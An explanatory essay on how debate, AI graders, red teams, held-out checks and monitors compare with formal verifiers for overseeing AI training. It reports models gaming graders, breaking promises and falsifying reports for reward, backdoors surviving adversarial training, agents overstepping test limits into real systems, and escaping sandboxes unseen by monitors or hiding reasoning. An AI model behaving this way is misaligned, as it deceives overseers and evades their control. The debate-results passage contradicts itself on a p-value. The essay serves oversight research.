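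Training on responses that also reasoned about ethics and values cut the rate of misalignment on the test to about 3%, and roughly three times as much of this data cut it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour, so the test results alone made the problem look closer to solved than it was. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on such cases. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training cases.

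A different data set, in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, worked better. About 3 million tokens (fragments of text) of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

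The two good test scores are different kinds of evidence. A model trained on near copies of the test may have learned only how to behave in similar scenes. The advice conversations didn't resemble the test, so a model trained on them had to generalize to score well.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why correct examples aren't enough. The paper found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand. Similarly, c = 3.1 and c = 5 pass the same four tests, though only one is valid.

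Optimizing for tests does not always fail like this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents tried to improve scores on several public benchmarks at once, and each attempt trained the target model for about half an hour on one processor. The best methods also reduced the failures on a held-out benchmark, in longer audit conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks and little training may have helped. Researchers also already knew how to measure these failures, but they may not know how to measure the risks that worry people most.

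### Learning what the grader wants

The learners discussed so far have fitted particular checks. A capable model could learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It differs from reward hacking, since a model can hack its reward by skipping difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader at all, and a reward-seeker may do honest work whenever it expects that to score well.

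Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues, from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides, because models may recognize a preference stated in a prompt as a test. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite, while a second copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

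The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints (saved stages) of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style, six pairings of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) and both directions of preference. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over each of the other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoint. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

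Another task tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

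In both columns, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint would have looked very honest to anyone who tested it only under the second belief. The model followed the same pattern in a second task, which tempted it to falsify regulatory reports.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of four evaluations the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to that model's weak training, and the original model did already favour the grader. Even so, the growth across checkpoints is stronger evidence than any single score. They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. On one coding feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for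 gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it using checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RL, and did not find it. A course project on a different model is weak evidence about o3, but it is a reason not to assume that every RL run produces reward-seekers.

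Other models also show signs of grader awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite the independent evaluator METR, which detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. They also cite Anthropic, which found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness of a grader need not affect behaviour, so this is weaker evidence than the o3 experiment.

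*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, notes that even a perfect grader may not be enough, because the model could behave differently where no grading takes place. This problem is separate from false acceptance, since it could arise even if the grader were right about every output it checks. A proof about a neural controller avoids the problem by covering every state in the region, including any that might distinguish a test from real use.

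### Why small advantages grow

Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident and half sound cautious, and both kinds are equally accurate. The grader accepts 60% of the confident answers and 40% of the cautious ones. If the model learns to reproduce the mix of accepted answers in each round of training, the confident share goes from 50% to 60% and then to 69%. The odds of a confident answer are multiplied by 1.5 each round, so after ten rounds 98% of answers sound confident, but they are no more accurate than before.

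Real training is messier, but researchers have begun to predict it with similar mathematics. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers a common RL method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. It gives the change in a behaviour's weight from one batch of answers as

Δθ = κη·π·Ā

where π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage over the rest of the group, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. At the same average advantage, a behaviour found in 40% of answers therefore gains weight 40 times as fast as one found in 1%. Over 318 training runs, a combination of starting share and advantage predicted changes in behaviour better than the starting share alone.

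A trait that earns no reward itself can also spread if it tends to occur in rewarded answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked three internal features of a model during training on mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether the feature rose or fell, but not with exactly how far.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more common. The aim is to find the pressures that spread misaligned traits, so that developers can deal with the cause.

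Varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore when training favours reward-seeking, and hypothesises that more varied training makes it more likely. A trick that works in one of 1,000 environments gets reinforcement only there, while working out what the grader rewards can get reinforcement in all of them. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a very low starting probability if the training is varied enough. The o3 results are compatible with this, but those checkpoints differ in how much RL they had, so they don't isolate the effect of variety.

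### Checks the learner never trains on

The most direct remedy is a second verifier that is not used in training. If it also has a 1% false acceptance rate and its errors are independent, it will reject 99% of the bad candidates that the first one accepted. In the hand example, V rises in about 14% of directions from the origin when c = 3.1, so a fresh check of 20 random directions would find the fault about 95% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues' audits provided this second check for Claude and showed that a much better test score had not brought a general improvement.

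A held-out verifier loses its value if it is used repeatedly. Suppose a team trains and submits a new candidate each time the held-out verifier rejects one. After 100 bad candidates, the chance of at least one false acceptance is again 63%, even if the team never trains directly on the verdicts. Detailed feedback makes this worse. A formal verifier should return the most informative counterexample it can, but a fallible verifier that explains each rejection also reveals what it checks.

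Developers can also limit how much they optimize. If the verifier's errors are independent, stopping early reduces the number of false acceptances but doesn't make each approval more reliable, because it cuts good and bad approvals in the same proportion. Stopping early helps more when training is moving candidates towards a blind spot. The early o3 checkpoint, whose honesty depended much less on beliefs about the grader, is indirect evidence for this. No experiment here establishes a safe stopping point, and developers who stop early give up some of the capability they are training for.

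There is better evidence for using varied checks. Rosu and Wang changed the reward to make it harder for their auditor to succeed by fooling itself. A judge compared two investigations of the same model, and half of the training used models with nothing planted in them, so the auditor could not do well by always raising an alarm. Trained this way, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. Haiku also scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms.

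More varied training situations also seem to help. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to their safety training, the model improved faster on the fictional dilemmas, even though none of the tasks needed the tools.

This fits poorly with the hypothesis that variety favours reward-seeking, but doesn't refute it. Varied training makes narrow tricks less useful. Either good behaviour or a general habit of pleasing graders could replace them, and both would improve scores on the dilemmas. Telling them apart requires an experiment like Højmark and colleagues', in which the grader's criteria differ from what the developers want.

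Developers therefore have reason to keep some checks out of training, including monitors of a model's internal activity. If they penalized every sign of grader awareness that a monitor detected, the model might stop showing those signs but still respond to the grader. Keeping a check secret isn't always enough either, because a reward-seeking model may behave well whenever it recognizes a test. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They recommend testing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training.

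## Debate, AI graders and red teams in place of a formal verifier

Debaters, AI graders, human reviewers and red teams can all take the place of a formal verifier. How far overseers can trust the result depends on how much these substitutes keep of what makes a formal verifier trustworthy. Five features matter most:

- *Fixed claim*: people decide what counts as success before the learner starts, and the learner can't change it.
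- *Checkable counterexamples*: when the verifier reports a failure, anyone can confirm it with a short calculation.
- *Conclusive search*: if the verifier completes its check without finding a counterexample, there is none in the stated region.
- *Independence*: the learner chooses the candidate but has no influence over how the verifier judges it.
- *Useful feedback*: each counterexample shows the learner what to change.

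Real solvers fall slightly short of this standard. dReal, for example, can report a near miss as a counterexample. Debate, AI graders and red teams fall much further short, though not all in the same ways.

### A certificate as a short debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other. Given a question, the systems take turns making short statements, and a person then judges which gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

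Checking a certificate can be a debate of this kind. In the system worked by hand earlier, V = x² + c·y² is valid only if c is above 4. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that c = 3.5 works. The other, Bob, answers with the state (2, 1), the judge calculates that V is rising there, and Bob wins. The claim ∃V ∀x Φ(V, x) requires two searches. Alice looks for V and Bob looks for x, so the judge only has to calculate Φ.

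With more turns, the judge can settle much harder questions. Suppose Alice claims that a program ends with the answer 7 after a million steps, and the judge has time to check just one step. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half of the run must contain a mistake, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and they continue in the same way until, after 20 rounds, a single step is left for the judge to check. More generally, Irving and colleagues show that a judge working alone in polynomial time can answer only questions in NP, while debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE.

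The result depends on optimal play. If Alice proposes c = 3.9999, Bob has to find one of the few directions in which V rises. If he tries a dozen states and gives up, Alice wins with an invalid certificate. Bob's failure to find a counterexample is therefore weaker evidence than a solver's completed check, and its strength depends on his skill.

In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When agents competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This was an easy setting for an honest debater because the pixels shown to the judge were real, whereas a debater in an ordinary argument can also make things up.

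A judge can settle some practical disputes by looking up a fact. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program and a second system that reviews it. The reviewer objects to one function, and the argument narrows to a single call to a software library, then to which version of the library the program uses. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the change.

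### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Bob can point to the faulty half of a program's run only if he can work out which half is faulty. The original theory assumed that the honest side could do an exponential amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption with protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For the software change, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works.

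Without that requirement, a dishonest debater can use what researchers call *obfuscated arguments*. Alice breaks an easy question into subclaims so difficult that Bob can't tell which is false, even if both of them know that something is wrong. If one subclaim in 100 is false and Bob has to challenge one at random, he loses 99 times out of 100. Obfuscated arguments appeared in debate experiments in 2020. They are a serious objection to debate, since one side may be more convincing simply because its argument is more tangled.

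In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If one of 100 subclaims is false and neither of them can locate it, Bob can give each a probability of 99%. Alice then can't pick a subclaim on which he is predictably wrong, so she gains nothing from obfuscation.

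Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims.

Suppose a conclusion needs all 100 subclaims to be true, and each has a 1% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false could be anywhere from 1%, if they are only ever false together, to 100%, if exactly one is always false. This argument is unstable, and the protocol may reject it even if it is correct. Now suppose the subclaims are 100 tests of a program, and the conclusion needs only 80 of them to hold. On average one is false, so the chance that more than 20 are false is below 5%, however the failures are related.

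The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting wrong ones, as neural certificate methods do. It seems best suited to conclusions that rest on much overlapping evidence. A proof checker such as Lean seems better suited to a mathematical proof in which every step has to hold.

The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the six authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. The corrected theorem still rests on two large assumptions. It treats people's answers to the smallest questions as the truth, so it offers no protection if those answers are wrong. It also assumes the game is at equilibrium, where neither side can do noticeably better by changing its strategy, and real training might not reach it.

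Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sets out what else an AI company would have to show before relying on debate. The sketch concerns an AI research agent that might sabotage its developer's work, for example by producing false results. The company would have to establish that:

- the agent has become good at the debate game
- an agent that is good at the game is mostly honest
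- the agent doesn't become much less honest once it is in use
- the setting in which it works can tolerate some errors

The theorems about debate are mainly relevant to the second claim. The last claim is a substantial concession. An agent that answers honestly 99.9% of the time may be good enough for running routine experiments, which others can repeat, but not for taking an action that nobody can undo.

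Honesty may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can answer truthfully and follow the rules but still disclose information in the transcript that people didn't want disclosed. Debate checks whether an answer is right, so people who also care about what else the debaters write need a separate check.

### How judges do in practice

Many debate experiments give the debaters information that the judge lacks. In 2024 Khan and colleagues asked questions about stories that only the debaters could read. After a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who answered without help. A program verified the debaters' quotations from the story, so the judges had some evidence that neither side could fake.

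Debate can also be compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes several experiments in which judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. People who use an AI assistant today are usually in the same position as these judges. Their assistant is presumably wrong less than half the time, so they should do better on average, but they have no opponent to warn them when it defends a wrong answer.

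Newer results are less encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people, and more than 40 with language models as judges, on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to understand. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. That is a real improvement, but picking one of two debaters at random would be right 50% of the time. There is no evidence that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, although the paper reports that it did. Accuracy there went from 50.6% to 58.4%, with a p-value of 1.0.

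Judges who were highly confident after the debate were more reliable than the rest. An overseer could act only on confident verdicts and treat the others as undecided, as engineers do when a solver returns no answer. This would reduce errors but leave many questions unanswered.

The failure of the weaker model judges is a bigger problem for debate than the modest human results, because people can't judge the huge number of debates that training requires. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weak judge can give a stronger model better training rewards with debate than with a single adviser or the answer alone, and its title suggests that it can. The two papers measure different things, and a judge that is poor at revising its judgement about a difficult discovery may still give useful rewards on other tasks. It is too early to conclude whether model judges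 work.

A judge can also respond to how a debater argues rather than to the evidence, whereas an SMT solver gives the same verdict on a formula however its author presents it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) separates style from content by giving each debater two plans. The content plan fixes the facts, the evidence and the conclusion, and the style plan changes only how the debater connects them. If a judge's verdict changes when only the style plan does, training will teach the debaters to use whichever style wins.

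### Provers and verifiers trained together

Some researchers keep an exact verifier and train the model to satisfy it. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit and colleagues train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed algorithm that the answer is right. They demonstrate this on the greatest common divisor, where the proof can be a pair of multipliers like those for 21 and 15 at the start. In more complex versions, the algorithm asks the model random questions. A wrong answer then has a small chance of passing, which designers can reduce by adding questions.

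These *self-proving models* keep most of the advantages of the formal loop. The claim is fixed, and persuasion doesn't affect the algorithm. A rejection is less informative, since the answer may be right even though the model failed to prove it. The main limitation is that a proof system for the task must already exist.

Where there is no such algorithm, the verifier can also be a trained model. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 on school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, while a "sneaky" prover acted as a red team, learning to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both provers' solutions and repeated the process.

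Kirchner and colleagues also gave the solutions to people with little time to check them. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. Training for a small verifier can make good work easier for people to follow. But the sneaky prover's ability to fool the small model also carried over to people, and someone who receives a solution may not know which kind of prover wrote it.

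DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language and learns from a verifier that grades them. DeepSeek found that the verifier could give a bad proof the right mark but cite errors that weren't there, so the company trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real. A confirmed error is then much like the checkable counterexample that a formal verifier provides. Using a lot of computation for each problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for undergraduates.

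To train the verifier on new proofs without human markers, DeepSeek has it grade each proof many times and labels the proof correct if no attempt finds a genuine error. This is a sensible way to make labels, but failing to find an error doesn't prove there is none. If the verifier consistently misses some kind of mistake, proofs containing it will enter the training data as correct, and the next verifier will learn to miss it too. Writing proofs in Lean avoids this problem but requires formalizing everything.

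### AI graders and human reviewers

An AI grader usually works from written instructions rather than a proof system, and some of its mistakes are crude. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that graders often accepted an "answer" consisting only of a colon, or of a phrase promising to solve the problem step by step. Developers can train a grader to reject these tricks. It is harder to make the grader as independent of the learner as a formal verifier is, because the grader reads text that the learner wrote, and some text will affect its judgement for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

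Graders also reject good work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier studies in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes invented problems. An invented bug is easy to dismiss if the critic has to supply an input that makes the program fail. A complaint that a summary is misleading has no such test, so a person has to read the original and decide.

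Taking a majority vote of unreliable judges can improve accuracy, but it helps less when they make the same mistakes, as judges who hear the same debate tend to do. If each judge is right 57.6% of the time, like the people in the discovery debates, and their errors are independent, a majority vote of 101 judges is right about 94% of the time. Suppose instead that on 30% of questions the wrong side has the more appealing argument, so each judge has only a 20% chance of being right. To average 57.6%, the judges must be right about 74% of the time on the other questions. The majority then gets nearly all of those questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 70% of the time overall, and adding a thousand more judges would not change that.

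Combining graders can still help a lot. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025) weighted many imperfect graders by their estimated reliability and used them to choose among repeated answers from an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The chosen answers had an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics problems, about the level of OpenAI's more heavily trained o3-mini. However, the answers were not meant to deceive the graders, and training a learner against the combination would push it to exploit mistakes the graders share.

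People have one advantage over all of these graders: they can notice that the question is wrong. The experts who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof replaced the theorem they had been given with stronger ones, which they could not have done if the claim had been fixed. An overseer who can revise the claim can repair a bad specification, but may also be persuaded to adopt a worse one.

In 2025, Engels and colleagues tested how much weaker an overseer can be than the AI system it oversees. They had language models of different strengths play four oversight games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for a hidden flaw in code, and a war game. They rated the players on the Elo scale, best known from chess, where a player 400 points behind an opponent scores about 9% on average. When overseers were 400 points weaker in general capability, they succeeded in 51.7% of debates, but in only 13.5%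 of Mafia games and about 10% of the time in the other two games.

Debate was the most favourable to the weaker side, which supports the idea that an equally capable opponent helps. Success in every game fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Engels and colleagues therefore also considered *nested* oversight, in which people supervise a somewhat stronger model, which supervises a stronger one, and so on. Smaller steps make each stage more reliable but add more stages that can fail. If failures are independent, ten stages that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed only about 60% of the time, whereas a sound formal verifier has no comparable limit.

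### Red teams

A red team searches for counterexamples much as an SMT solver does, but it can never declare the search complete. The counterexamples it does find can be very good evidence. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

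The nine failures refute any claim that the model always stays within its instructions. Forty-three clean runs would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate in that exercise was below about 7%. They would have shown nothing about other exercises. A failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs has only about a 4% chance of appearing in 43 runs. The search itself also caused harm, whereas a solver can look for a bad state in a set of equations without harming anything.

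Developers can train a model on the failures they find and then search for more, which is called *adversarial training*. Redwood Research tried this in 2022 with a classifier meant to catch every passage in which somebody gets hurt. Training on the failures the red team found doubled the time that people with a search tool needed to find another failure, from 13 minutes to 26. This is useful progress and might deter a casual attacker. But people still found failures, and their search time measures how hard they had to look rather than how many failures remained.

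Adversarial training can also hide a fault. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to misbehave whenever a certain marker appeared in its prompt. A red team that didn't know the marker found other prompts that set off the same behaviour. Further training stopped the model from responding to those prompts, but it still misbehaved when the real marker appeared. In effect, the training had taught it to recognize its marker more precisely. Somebody who saw only the red team's results would have thought the model was safer.

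A search can miss failures because nobody looked in the right place. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during other tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. It found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident.

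Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, especially since the search found every known case again. But the result still depends on which signs of internet access the first scan looked for, and on Claude's willingness and ability to recognize misconduct by Claude.

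### Low risk and weak evidence for it

Companies combine evidence of this kind into an overall case that a model is safe. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rests on eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities, and another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Support for the latter claim includes experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models, and an assessment of the models themselves. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in situations that are hard to find.

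These claims are estimates and don't work like proof rules. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, examined the argument in October and agreed that the risk was probably low (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They judged the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

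That last doubt matters most. Suppose a method always reports low risk when the risk is low, and also does so 90% of the time when the risk is high. Its report of low risk then raises the odds that the risk is low by a factor of only about 1.1, however much work went into it. The reason METR gave for agreeing, limited capabilities, also offers less reassurance with each new model. By contrast, a valid barrier certificate for a robot still holds for that robot after engineers build a smarter one.

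Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during publication. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The public couldn't have found this out independently, whereas anyone can recheck a published certificate.

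METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May about another of Anthropic's risk claims, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence that included its own tests of the model, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing response as a "no". In both cases the outside reviewers had to judge the quality of the company's argument separately from whether its conclusion was right.

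### Monitors and what they can see

Once a model is in use, the verifier is often a monitor, usually another language model that reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. It can block harmful actions before they take effect. It has the same role as the runtime monitors for neural certificates, but its output is a judgement rather than a proof.

*Monitoring Monitorability* shows that monitors do better when they can read an agent's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that leading models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. Access to reasoning is the best case for monitoring, but it depends on the agent writing down what matters, so the learner supplies much of the verifier's evidence.

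That evidence is getting worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports AISI's results from testing new models before release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI had warned of this in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.), which drew on 25 interviews with experts to assess how oversight was likely to change.

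A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives the main figures from the December report. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

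In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

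So the 45% measures how often this kind of monitor misses an escape when a capable model attempts one, which is the figure an overseer needs. It does not estimate how often Claude escapes from sandboxes in ordinary use. Oversight is also harder when models are aware of monitoring. In 96% of the runs in one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

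Models may become harder to monitor as they improve, even if no one intends it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction, and some changes in model design, to stronger reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

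AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) puts monitoring alongside ordinary computer and network security, which is probably right. A sandbox that a model can't leave protects people even if the monitor detects nothing, and engineers can specify its security and sometimes prove it.

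The table compares each method with the formal loop.

| Method | Fixed claim | Checkable counterexamples | Conclusive search | Independence | Useful feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Yes | Yes, apart from near misses | Yes, if the check finishes | Yes, apart from bugs and rounding | Yes |
| Self-proving model | Yes | A failed proof may hide a right answer | Yes for each answer, with a small chance of error | Yes | Limited |
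| Debate | The question is fixed, but the judge's standards may shift | Yes, if the dispute narrows to a simple fact | No, it depends on the opponent's skill | No, the debaters try to persuade the judge | Yes, but it also rewards persuasion |
| Trained verifier | Yes, where the right answers are known | Partly, if another model confirms the errors | No | No, the prover trains against it | Yes |
| AI grader or monitor | Loosely, through instructions | Sometimes, but it may invent faults | No | No, it reads what the learner writes | Yes, but it can reveal blind spots |
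| Human reviewer | People can revise it, for better or worse | Often | No | Partly, since people can be misled | Yes, but it is slow |
| Red team | Often open-ended | Usually, from a record of the run | No | Partly, since a model may recognize a test | Yes, but training may fix only the cases found |
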